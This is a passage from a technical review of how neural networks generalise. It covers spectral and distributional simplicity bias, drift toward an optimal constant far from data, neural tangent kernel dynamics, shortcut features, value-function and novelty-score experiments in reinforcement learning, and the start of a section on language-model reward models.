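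Some networks also cannot learn certain simple functions at all. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms cannot represent waves of odd frequency. It can fit a wave that repeats four times around a circle but not one that repeats three times. Adding bias terms solves the problem.

These experiments support the claim about learning order, but one of them also shows why that claim is little help in predicting what a network does away from the data. Rahaman and colleagues trained two copies of a network, with different random starting weights, to classify points on a 20-petal flower-shaped curve by whether a high-frequency wave was above or below 0.5 at each point. The copies had the same architecture, data and bias towards low frequencies, and both were almost perfectly accurate on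 the curve, yet they disagreed over large areas of the plane around it.

### Simple statistics come first

Networks also learn simple properties of the data before complicated ones. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, showed this by training the same network, from the same starting weights, on CIFAR-10 and on three imitations of it. The crudest imitation drew each class's images from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the real ones, so they looked like coloured noise. The other two came from image generators of increasing quality.

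Refinetti and colleagues tested every network on real photographs. An 18-layer convolutional network trained on the Gaussian noise was as accurate as one trained on the real images for about the first 50 training steps. Networks trained on images from the first generator were as accurate for about 1,000 steps, and those trained on images from the second for about 2,000. So early in training, the network gained nothing from properties of the images beyond their means and covariances. Refinetti and colleagues call this tendency *distributional simplicity bias*. A network already trained on ImageNet went through the same stages faster.

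Because two networks can have the same accuracy without computing the same function, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. In one test, they altered images of one class so that each pixel's distribution matched that of another class. A photograph of a Pekinese given the pixel distribution of goldfish pictures still looks like a dog, with slightly reddish fur. Between about 16 and 4,000 training steps, the networks tended to assign such images to the class whose pixel distribution had been used. The effect peaked at around step 512 and then faded as the networks began to rely on higher-order structure.

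Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and longer sequences in text correspond to the means, covariances and higher moments of images. They tested language models on artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or of adjacent pairs. During training, the models' loss on this text fell and then rose, as it had for the image classifiers. Later it fell again, to a lower level than before, because the models had learned to work out a text's statistics from the text itself.

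This differs from spectral bias, as an experiment with a single neuron shows. Refinetti and colleagues trained the neuron to distinguish two rectangular clouds of points. Its decision boundary was a straight line throughout training, so the function never became more complex, but the line's direction changed. At first the direction depended only on the two class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on fourth-order statistics, which brought the line close to the perfect boundary.

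The reverse can happen too. If one class is at 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and +1, the smooth function x² separates them, but a learner that uses only means cannot, because both classes have the same mean. Spectral bias concerns the shape of the learned function, while distributional simplicity bias concerns which regularities in the inputs the learner has used.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also treat the two as distinct, though they suggest a possible common cause, which is still a conjecture. Networks may favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and natural data may contain many patterns with low frequencies and simple statistics. The lazy regime looks like an incomplete explanation. The linear approximation in the parameters breaks down early in networks that learn features, but Refinetti and colleagues found that the match between real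 images and the best imitation lasted for almost all of training.

### Far from the data: a constant or a straight line

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions tended to drift towards a constant, rather than becoming erratic as many researchers had expected. This *optimal constant* is the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error it is the average training label, and for a classifier it is the overall frequency of each class.

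They tested image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a set of inputs was, they trained a second, simpler model to tell those inputs apart from the training data. The more easily this model could do so, the closer the main network's predictions usually were to the optimal constant.

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes and for declining to answer. The reward was 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for declining. The average reward for naming a class at random was therefore 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. As they added noise to the images, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for the classes and 0 for declining. A policy that picked the option with the highest predicted reward declined more and more often.

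This caution came from the reward scheme. If the penalty for a wrong class had been only 0.05, the average reward for naming a class would have been 0.055, and the same drift would have led the policy to guess. The network learns its optimal constant from the labels, whereas kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel usually has a prior mean of zero whatever the labels are. Kernel regression would behave the same way if the user subtracted the average label before fitting and added it back afterwards.

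Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's later layers. Familiar inputs produce activations along the few directions that the weights amplify. Activations from unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so they shrink from layer to layer until the bias terms dominate the output. In the networks they examined, the bias terms alone produced an output close to the optimal constant.

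This seems to conflict with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, under which a ReLU network's predictions approach a straight line along any ray from the origin. But the two results concern different changes to the input. If a ReLU network's only bias term is a constant b added to the output, then

f(x) = b + ‖x‖ g(direction of x),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. Rotating or blurring a photograph changes the direction of its list of pixel values much more than the length. The drift to a constant occurs when g is small in the new direction, while the straight line appears when the direction stays fixed and the length grows. Suppose b is 2 and g is 0.05 in some unfamiliar direction. An input of length 10 gets a prediction of 2.5, close to the constant, but an input of length 1,000 in the same direction gets 52.

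The straight-line theorem does not carry over directly to networks that normalise their activations, as language models do. Kang and colleagues saw activations shrink both with and without normalisation. The drift to a constant is therefore the more plausible guide for language models. The evidence on text is thin, because it comes from one set of product reviews, and Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. A model may well be less confident about reviews it gets wrong, even when they are not especially unfamiliar.

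*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network whose predictions diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, flattens out on one side and keeps growing on the other.

Kang and colleagues also found two cases in which predictions moved away from the constant. In the first, they altered images to make a digit classifier fail. These adversarial images produced larger activations than ordinary ones, perhaps because the alterations had aligned them with the network's weights. The second case involved a model that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions drifted to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when they were speckled, possibly because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. The adversarial case is more worrying for learned rewards, because optimising a policy is also a search for inputs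 that produce extreme outputs.

### How far the kernel moves

A finite network's NTK can be computed from its gradients at any point in training, so researchers can test directly whether the kernel stays fixed. *Deep Learning versus Kernel Learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that the kernel changed rapidly during the first few passes over the training data and more slowly afterwards. Within three or four passes, the network's current kernel outperformed its initial one by a factor of three. After 15% to 45% of training, a predictor based on the current kernel matched the fully trained network.

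*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) found that the kernel kept changing for most of training. This weakens the idea, suggested by the results above, that networks might learn a kernel early and then behave much like kernel regression. In several realistic settings, test error also fell faster with more training data for networks than for their initial kernels. Kernels taken from networks already trained on a fixed number of examples also improved more slowly than the networks.

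A difference in how fast error falls with more data matters more than a fixed gap in accuracy. Suppose a network's error falls as n^(−0.5) with n examples and its kernel's error as n^(−0.25). A hundred times as much data then cuts the network's error to a tenth but the kernel's only to about a third. A kernel that describes a network well in a small experiment could therefore describe it poorly in a larger one.

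The kernel measured after training might still describe the final function, even if the initial kernel could not have predicted it. For a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, there is even an exact identity. Multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by αᴸ, and differentiating this relation at α = 1 gives

f(x; θ) = (1/L) θ · ∇f(x; θ).

The trained function is thus a sum of the final kernel's features weighted by θ/L at every input, including inputs outside the training data. But this identity holds for any network weights, trained or untrained, so it isn't evidence that the network behaves like kernel regression, which may weight the same features differently.

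A network with three parameters shows how large the difference can be. Its score is a(w₁L + w₂Q), where L is now an answer's length and Q its quality. The correct score is Q, but L equals Q in every training answer. Gradient flow on the squared error starts from a = 0.71, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5, where the network scores every training answer as 0. Training ends at a = 1, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the network fits the training data perfectly, but its score is the answer's length and doesn't depend on quality.

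For a long, bad answer with L = 1 and Q = −1, the trained network gives a score of 1. Kernel regression with the initial kernel, including the remnant of the initial function, gives 0.71. The final kernel is 2LL′ + QQ′, and kernel regression with it gives 1/3. All three fit the training data and give the bad answer a positive score, but the final kernel's prediction is further from the network's score than the initial kernel's.

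The final kernel may be more useful for identifying which features a network has learned. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested this on two small networks whose features researchers already understood. One stored more features than it had units, and the other performed modular addition. In both, the kernel's leading eigenfunctions lined up with the known features. Changes in the eigenvalues also helped show when the second network switched from memorising its examples to generalising. However, a developer can compute the final kernel only after training the network, and Lin did not test whether it predicts outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

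### Simple features and intended ones

A network's bias towards simple functions can hold exactly and still lead it to learn something its developer did not intend. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this with images that each showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. In training, 0 always went with a car and 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, but did not change when they shuffled the photographs.

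The paper also proves a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks. In its synthetic data, a single threshold on one coordinate separates the classes, while along another coordinate the classes alternate in bands. The second coordinate would allow a wider margin between the classes, yet gradient descent trains the network to rely almost entirely on the first, making the weights on it larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input coordinates.

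The paired pictures resemble the long-answer case because the training data give no reason to prefer one feature to the other. The experiment shows that networks can ignore a feature when an equally predictive but easier one is available. It does not show that frequency makes the difference, since digits also vary less than vehicles, their classes have more distinct average images, and a nearly linear rule can tell them apart. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that networks start by learning an almost linear classifier, but it did not establish which measure of complexity grows as training continues.

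In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a series of models with a constrained form of gradient descent meant to make later models learn additional features. The middle layers of later models carried much more information about CIFAR photographs than those of early models. Yunis reports that this method overcame spurious correlations in simple settings. On a broader test with unfamiliar images, however, groups of these models did no better than groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Another method improved results on images, but Yunis found no version of it that helped with language models. Learning a neglected feature in a controlled task is evidently not enough to make a model robust elsewhere.

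A network's bias towards simple functions depends on its design. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks with random weights and found that ReLU units, residual connections and layer normalisation biased them towards simple functions, while other components could bias them towards functions of almost any complexity. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned new activation functions for particular tasks. On images, the best ones closely resembled ReLUs, but on some tabular, regression and shortcut-learning problems, activation functions with a bias towards more complex functions worked better.

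Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, instead measure the complexity of the trained network itself. They fit a polynomial to the network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points, and give more weight to terms of higher degree. Across 27 training configurations of one network on CIFAR-10, this measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than several standard alternatives. Penalising complexity during training improved performance on image and text classification and in reinforcement learning. Because the lines run between data points, the measure covers regions within the data better than regions beyond it.

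A bias that exists before training may also disappear during it. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of a network's random starting weights and measured how much the trained network's accuracy depended on it. With plain stochastic gradient descent, small steps and batches of 128 images, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 58.6%, even though every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels. Training for 5,000 passes over the data hardly changed this spread.

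With Adam, the difference was only 4.3 percentage points. It vanished under a standard, well-tuned recipe with larger steps, momentum and a penalty on large weights, which reached 94.2% accuracy. Slow gradient descent most resembles the gradient flow that kernel theory assumes, so starting weights mattered most in the networks closest to the theory. However, Das and colleagues measured accuracy only on ordinary test images. Two networks that classify those images the same way could still respond differently to unusual inputs because they started from different weights.

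### When more data changes the chosen feature

If an easy feature is slightly less accurate than a harder one, enough data should eventually favour the harder one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when the switch will happen by treating learning as data compression. Someone who wants to send the training labels in as few bits as possible can first send a model that predicts them and then send corrections. For a model p and N examples, the part of the cost that depends on the choice of model is

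L(p) + N D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label because its predictions are imperfect. A simple model has a low fixed cost, while an accurate one costs less per example. The totals are equal at

N* = [L(complex) − L(simple)] / [D(simple) − D(complex)].

If the complex model takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per label, the switch to it comes at 5,000 examples. If the two models are equally accurate on the training distribution, the complex one saves no bits per label, and no amount of data will cause a switch. This is true of the paired digits and vehicles, and of a set of comparisons in which the better answer is always longer.

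Marty and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5, with colour as an easy but unreliable clue. To estimate how many bits each feature would require, they trained networks on data with every other feature shuffled, and added up the excess loss until each network had learned the unshuffled feature. On this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples.

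Marty and colleagues then trained new networks on the full images with different amounts of data. To find which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured the loss of accuracy. As predicted, networks trained on little data relied on colour and those trained on more relied on shape. When colour was made less reliable, the networks switched to shape with less data. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually instead of all at once.

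More data can also make a network less robust. In a second set of experiments, each image carried a watermark that revealed its source and so helped predict the label. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit's shape, because there were many watermark patterns to memorise. With more data, they learned the watermarks instead, which would mislead them on images from a new source. The more patterns there were, the more data it took for this to happen. A developer who collects more data to eliminate one shortcut could therefore end up with a network that uses a more complicated one.

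The predictions were accurate, and they required neither a fixed kernel nor a choice of coordinates for measuring frequency. But Marty and colleagues knew the competing features beforehand and could train a network on each one separately. They also assumed that each candidate model uses only one kind of feature, whereas real features overlap. Pretraining should change the switching points, because a model that has already learned part of a complex feature needs fewer additional bits to describe the rest. They did not test this effect, since all their networks started from random weights.

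## Experiments on value functions

Many experiments on value functions report the agent's return, the total reward it collects, which measures the accuracy of its values only indirectly. Adding 50 to the value of every action leaves the agent's choices unchanged, so a badly wrong value function can still produce an excellent return. But an error of 0.1 can greatly reduce the return if it reverses the order of two actions at a critical step. Only a few studies measure value errors directly, and fewer do so on states outside the training data.

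### Underfitting in a toy task

Yang and colleagues built a task small enough to calculate the true values. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the state. There are two actions, and each moves the agent according to its own random piecewise-linear function with 10 kinks. They divided the states into 1,000 bins and recorded the result of both actions from the middle of each bin, which gave 2,000 transitions. They trained a ReLU network with four layers of 400 units on these transitions using fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that repeatedly trains a network on targets computed from its own earlier estimates.

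After 400 passes over the data, the network's values were much smoother than the true ones. To test whether learning from its own predictions was the cause, Yang and colleagues trained the same network directly on the true values. It still underfitted, and so did a network with 12 layers. Training the four-layer network for 2,000 passes produced a good fit. The four-layer network could therefore represent the values, but gradient descent needed more than 400 passes to fit them.

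If learning time grows as the square of the frequency, as it does for a two-layer ReLU network with inputs on a circle, five times as many passes should let the network learn frequencies about 2.2 times as high. This estimate is rough, because the experiment used a deeper network and the Adam optimiser. The experiment's result supports the claim about learning order, but it doesn't test the claim about off-data behaviour, because the training data covered the whole range of states evenly.

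As γ or the horizon grows, high frequencies make up a larger share of the optimal values in such tasks. Yang and colleagues measured this with a single slow sine wave as the reward, so the other frequencies must have come from the dynamics and from taking the maximum over actions.

### The same layer for opposite reasons

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with Fourier features, sine waves of the inputs with random frequencies and phases. Higher frequencies in this layer give the kernel larger eigenvalues for fast components and make similarity fade more quickly with distance. With this layer, the network fitted the toy values in 400 passes.

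Yang and colleagues then tried the layer on eight simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agents used soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy (the actor) alongside a value network (the critic). Agents with Fourier features learned faster on the harder tasks and about equally fast on the easier ones. When training a four-legged robot to run, they needed a sixth as many updates to match the ordinary network's performance. The improvement came from the critic, since using the layer only in the actor made no difference. Critics with Fourier features also had lower value errors during training, especially early on, when data were scarce.

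Training for longer, which had worked in the toy task, was less reliable here. More updates per sample helped an ordinary network control a two-legged walker, but made its performance collapse on the four-legged robot.

Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, used a very similar layer for the opposite purpose. They argue that ordinary critics fit too much of the high-frequency error in their TD targets, so they started the layer at low frequencies to filter this error out. For a two-layer version with inputs on a sphere of radius 1, they derived the tangent kernel

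K(x, x′) = (1 + cos θ) exp[σ²(cos θ − 1)],

where θ is the angle between the inputs and σ is the standard deviation of the initial frequencies. Take two inputs at right angles. With σ = 0.001, their similarity is half of an input's similarity to itself. It falls to 18% with σ = 1 and to 0.006% with σ = 3.

With σ between 0.001 and 0.01, Li and Pathak's agents learned clearly faster than ordinary agents on six of eight Control Suite tasks and slightly faster on the other two. When they added random noise to the TD targets, agents with the low-frequency layer kept more of their performance than ordinary agents did. The layer did not consistently help PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that depends less on an accurate critic. This fits the idea that the layer helps by filtering errors out of the critic's targets.

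Both groups also tried training without a target network, which made ordinary critics fail on every task. Yang and colleagues' agents still learned on five of eight tasks, two of them without loss of performance, and Li and Pathak's agents learned on every task they tried except a humanoid robot. Yang and colleagues attribute this stability to a more local kernel, which brings learning closer to meeting Achiam and colleagues' convergence condition. Li and Pathak attribute it to a smoother fit, and note that small values of σ worked best even though the condition favours large ones. The returns are compatible with either explanation.

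The two groups' settings suggest that their critics differed less than their explanations did. Yang and colleagues control the typical frequency with a bandwidth, which they divide by the number of inputs. They used bandwidths of 1 to 5 in the toy task, but only 0.0001 to 0.003 in the control tasks. Over inputs of ordinary size, sine waves this slow are almost straight lines. Their control agents therefore started with very low frequencies, as Li and Pathak's did, so these results are poor evidence that a critic needs high frequencies from the start. The frequencies can also rise during training. Li and Pathak found that the standard deviation of the frequencies grew from about 0.001 to about 0.1, and a kernel calculated at the start would not reflect this change.

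### When smoothing helps

A short calculation shows how both groups can be right about different tasks. Suppose the true value contains an amount a of some fast component, and the training target for that component also contains an independent random error with standard deviation s. If the network picks up a share g of whatever the target contains, the expected squared error is

(1 − g)²a² + g²s².

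The term with a measures underfitting, and the term with s measures the noise that the network has fitted. Their sum is smallest when g = a²/(a² + s²). With a = 1, the best g is 0.8 if s is 0.5, but only 0.2 if s is 2. When Yang and colleagues trained on the true values, s was zero, so a faster fit could only help. With very noisy TD targets, it may be better to leave out most of the fast component.

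Li and Pathak found examples of both problems. In a grid world with 256 states, where the true values averaged about 15, an ordinary critic's estimates grew to many times that size. A critic with the low-frequency layer either settled at the right level or overestimated by less. In a 64 × 64 grid scattered with lava, the true values changed sharply from one square to the next. An ordinary network trained directly on these values blurred those of neighbouring squares together, so an agent relying on it could not have navigated the narrow corridors through the lava. A network with σ = 3 reproduced the values exactly.

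Li and Pathak acknowledge that filtering by frequency cannot help when the noise and the true values have similar frequencies. The calculation also covers only states in the training data, so a network could bring both kinds of error close to zero on those states and still assign the wrong value to a new one.

### A stronger simplicity bias in larger networks

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) builds the preference for smooth functions into the network's design. The network rescales each input using its running mean and variance, adds each block's input to its output (a residual connection), and uses layer normalisation. To compare designs, the researchers gave each one random weights 100 times and computed its output on a two-dimensional grid of 90,000 points. They calculated the average frequency of each output, weighting each frequency by its strength. A design's simplicity score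 is the inverse of this average frequency, averaged over the 100 sets of weights.

Designs with higher scores achieved higher returns on difficult Control Suite tasks with humanoid and dog-like robots. Compared with an ordinary network, residual connections raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation by 150 and the full SimBa design by 550. On the humanoid tasks, the ordinary network performed worse as it grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, while SimBa improved. Making the critic larger generally improved performance, but making the actor larger tended to reduce it.

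The correlation does not establish that a preference for low frequencies caused the improvement. The comparison covers only a few designs, and their components have other effects. Layer normalisation also prevented values from diverging in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The simplicity score describes an untrained network with two inputs, whereas the robots' states can have dozens of dimensions or more. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested SimBa on 51 control tasks, but they measured returns and success rates, which are weak evidence of whether its value estimates are accurate on states outside the data.

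### How TD training changes generalisation

Lyle and colleagues studied generalisation between states more directly. Let X be the states that training updates and x a state that it never updates. With a fixed kernel and starting values V₀, the estimate at x is

V(x) = V₀(x) + K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹[V(X) − V₀(X)].

The predicted value of an unseen state depends on how much the predictions for the training states have changed during training. TD learning tends to learn the smooth, long-term part of the value late, so early in training even a smooth kernel can transfer little of it to unseen states.

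The training loss does not reliably show whether this part has been learned. Lyle and colleagues showed that an error of one unit in a component with eigenvalue μ adds (1 − γμ)² to the squared TD error, if the components are orthogonal. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.0001 for a constant error and 2.2 for a component with μ = −0.5, so the loss can be small even when all the values are wrong by the same large amount.

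Lyle and colleagues tested the effect of early targets by training networks on rapidly varying functions and then fine-tuning them on a value function. They measured the loss on the training states and on a finer set of states between them, and found that the networks interpolated badly. The experiment directly measures value error away from the training states, but only within their range. It also doesn't show that the networks' features had changed, because kernel regression would also leave a remnant of the earlier function between the training states.

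Their measurements of trained agents give clearer evidence of a change in features. For each of many transitions, they took one training step on it and recorded how the estimates changed at all the sampled states. The *update rank* is the approximate rank of the resulting matrix. For a lookup table, each step changes only one entry, so the rank is as high as possible. If a network had only one parameter, every step would change the estimates in the same pattern, and the rank would be 1.

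In Atari games with frequent rewards, deep Q-networks started with a low update rank, but after about 5 million frames they behaved much more like lookup tables. Networks trained without rewards kept a low rank. TD training on frequent rewards therefore made the networks generalise less between states than they did with random weights. A fixed kernel cannot represent this change, so the initial kernel would have overestimated how far each update spread to other states.

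Lyle and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained agents on 10 levels of each game in ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Early in training, critics trained only on TD targets had the highest update ranks, and policy networks had the lowest.

A network that never sees the early targets should avoid this problem. Lyle and colleagues therefore trained fresh networks to imitate fully trained ones, a method called distillation. In Atari games, the new networks changed their actions less when the researchers added noise to an image or blended two images. In ProcGen, imitating a trained policy clearly improved scores on new levels in five of the games.

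However, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that the extra smoothness did not significantly improve results on new tasks that were unlike the training environment. Smoothness seems to help most when new states resemble familiar ones. The distillation tests measured actions and scores, so they do not show how much the value estimates themselves improved.

### Complexity measured in the weights

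*Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Garbers, 2026) measures a critic's complexity from its weights instead of its output. A weight matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions. Garbers divides each amount by their total to get shares pᵢ, then calculates the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is high when many directions contribute equally and low when a few dominate.

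Entropy is a different property from frequency. Doubling every weight in a layer leaves the entropy unchanged but can make the critic's output twice as steep. A correlation between entropy and performance would therefore not by itself support an explanation based on spectral bias.

Garbers trained 360 agents on two simple control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, using PPO and TD3, an algorithm with two critics. With TD3, runs with lower entropy tended to have higher returns (the correlations were −0.67 on Pendulum and −0.65 on HalfCheetah). The correlations were weaker with PPO, at 0.03 and −0.21. The runs also differed in learning rate, initial weights and weight decay, any of which could have affected both entropy and return.

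A second experiment added a penalty on entropy to the critic's loss. On Pendulum with TD3, the strongest penalty lowered the entropy from 2.23 to 1.76, but the average return stayed at −1,334. Garbers also compared the critics' estimates with the returns that their policies obtained from the same states. On average, the critics underestimated these returns by 227 without the penalty and by 224 with it.

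On HalfCheetah, the weakest penalty raised the average return from −789 to −712, while the entropy fell only from 2.81 to 2.80. Each average came from two runs, and the standard error without the penalty was 235, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The experiment measured value errors only at states the current policy visited. It gives little reason to think that lowering this kind of complexity makes a critic more accurate.

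### Critics that reason before they score

Developers also use critics to train language models by reinforcement learning. On a maths problem, the critic estimates the probability that a partly written solution will end in the right answer. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared two designs in *Bringing Value Models Back*. A discriminative critic turns the language model's internal state directly into a number. A generative critic writes out its reasoning, then gives a score from 0 to 10.

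The researchers estimated the true values by having the policy complete each partial solution several times and averaging the results. They then measured the critics' mean squared errors on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem.

| Problems | Shift from training | Discriminative critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
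| Math500 (easier maths) | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 (harder maths) | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The discriminative critic's error is lower on AIME24 than on the training problems, so it does not rise steadily with the shift. One likely reason is that the error also depends on how hard the problems are. If the policy fails nearly every problem in a set, a critic that always predicts a number close to zero will have a small error, even if it cannot recognise good reasoning. Comparing the two critics on the same problems is therefore more informative. The generative critic had the lower error on all four sets, and its advantage was larger on the unfamiliar ones.

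Shan and colleagues also asked each critic to pick the best of several possible next steps for the same problem, so that predicting a typical success rate would not help. With eight candidates, the generative critic chose the best one 33% of the time and the discriminative critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The discriminative critic's error hardly changed as the researchers increased its size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, but it varied widely between random seeds. The generative critic improved with size and varied less. Shan and colleagues argue that some value functions take more sequential steps to compute than a language model can perform in a single pass. This is a different problem from the underfitting in Yang and colleagues' toy task, where the same network succeeded after longer training.

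The theoretical argument relies on specially constructed tasks and on a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, so it doesn't prove that maths problems are this hard. The generative critic also used much more computation and received extra training on reasoning written by GPT-5. The experiment shows that it generalised better, but not which of these differences was responsible. Spectral bias doesn't obviously explain the gap, since the kernel theory concerns a single function fitted to data, not a critic that writes out intermediate steps.

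More accurate values led to only a modest improvement in the policy. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the one trained with a discriminative critic. Each round of training with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much compute.

### Why a novelty score collapses

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try an unfamiliar action to check its value. One safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the estimated value of such actions. Random network distillation (RND) provides the penalty. It trains a predictor network, using only inputs in the dataset, to match the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. If the predictor makes a large error on a new input, the system treats that input as novel.

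RND can give low scores to inputs far from all the data. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on points around a circle and found that the empty middle scored as low as the circle itself. An agent relying on these scores would apply almost no penalty in the middle, despite having no data there.

To explain the failure, they treat the predictor as kernel regression with its tangent kernel K, and the random network as a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel k. If the random network has many outputs, the novelty score at x approaches

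k(x, x) − 2A k(X, x) + A k(X, X) Aᵀ, with A = K(x, X)[K(X, X) + λI]⁻¹.

Suppose there is one training input, the ridge λ is zero, and every input has similarity 1 to itself under both kernels. If a new input has similarity p to the training input under K and similarity q under k, its novelty score is 1 − 2pq + p². With p = q = 0.9, the score is 0.19, because the predictor extends the random function correctly. If q is 0.1 instead, the score rises to 1.63, because the random function changes much more between the two inputs than the predictor does.

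In standard RND, the predictor and the random network usually have the same architecture, so they tend to favour the same smooth components. On the training inputs, training leaves 0.8% of the squared error in a component whose eigenvalue under K is ten times the ridge, and 83% if the eigenvalue is a tenth of the ridge. The 83% adds little to the score if the random network's function contains little of that component to begin with.

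Jeong and colleagues therefore replaced the random network with random cosine waves. A bandwidth α controls how quickly these waves vary, and a smaller α puts more of the function into components that are hard for the predictor to learn. On a two-dimensional dataset, the correlation between the formula and trained networks' scores rose from about 0.65 with 4 outputs to about 0.97 with 64.

This is good evidence for the kernel calculation, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose the random function, so they knew its kernel, and it had no meaningful structure that might have led the predictor to learn new features. A reward or value function usually does have such structure, and its kernel is usually unknown.

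The change also raised the agents' average normalised score across 18 datasets of simulated robot movement, from 82.5 with standard RND to 87.8. These scores measure returns, so it is unclear from them whether the critics' errors on unfamiliar actions became smaller.

Reducing the bandwidth α can make irrelevant noise look novel. Suppose each observation includes ten noise inputs with standard deviation s. If α equals s, the random function's values at two observations of the same state have an average correlation of only 0.004, so the agent may keep treating a familiar state as new. Raising α to 10s increases the correlation to 0.91, but may also hide differences between states that matter for the task. Jeong and colleagues suggest using separate bandwidths for relevant and irrelevant inputs, which requires knowing which inputs are relevant.

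## Experiments on reward models built from language models

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a linear readout to a pretrained language model. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and the readout converts this list into a score. A kernel for such a model compares answers by their hidden representations, so two answers can count as similar even if they share no words.

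### What "low frequency" means for text

Let h(a) be the hidden representation of an answer a together with its prompt, and u the weights of the readout, so that the score is r(a) = u·h(a). If training changes only u, the kernel is

K(a, b) = h(a)·h(b).

This kernel stays fixed throughout training. If training also changes the language model's own parameters θ, the tangent kernel has a second part:

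K(a, b) = h(a)·h(b) + Σ_θ [u·∂h(a)/∂θ] [u·∂h(b)/∂θ].

If the readout u starts at zero, the second part of the kernel is zero at first and becomes nonzero as soon as u changes, so the kernel has to change at least a little.

A reward has a low frequency in this setting if it changes little between answers that the pretrained model represents similarly. Suppose a reward is high for reassuring statements such as "The bridge is safe" and "The structure can bear the load", and low for "The bridge is not safe". If similarity means shared words, this reward has a high frequency, because "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by only one word. The same reward varies slowly across hidden representations if the language model places "The bridge is not safe" far from the other two sentences, even though those two share only one word.

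For a linear readout on fixed representations, the eigenfunctions are the main directions in which the representations vary, and each eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. When the readout is trained on comparisons, the relevant variation is between answers to the same prompt. The claim about learning order still applies, because the theory of kernel regression works for essentially arbitrary input distributions, as *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) notes.

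*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) finds that, in very deep networks in a linearised regime, spectral bias also favours the main directions of variation in the dataset. One of its examples passes a single number through many sine waves whose random frequencies have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The similarity of two inputs a distance d apart is then proportional to exp(−σ²d²/2) cos(μd). With μ = 0, this kernel favours slow waves, as usual. With μ = 10 and σ = 1, it favours waves with frequencies near 10 and hardly learns slow ones. A pretrained language model is a far more complicated first layer, but it similarly influences which functions are favoured. If answers to a prompt differ mostly in length and tone, a reward for length or tone is the "low-frequency" one, even if a person would consider a different reward simpler.

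### Does fine-tuning act like kernel regression?

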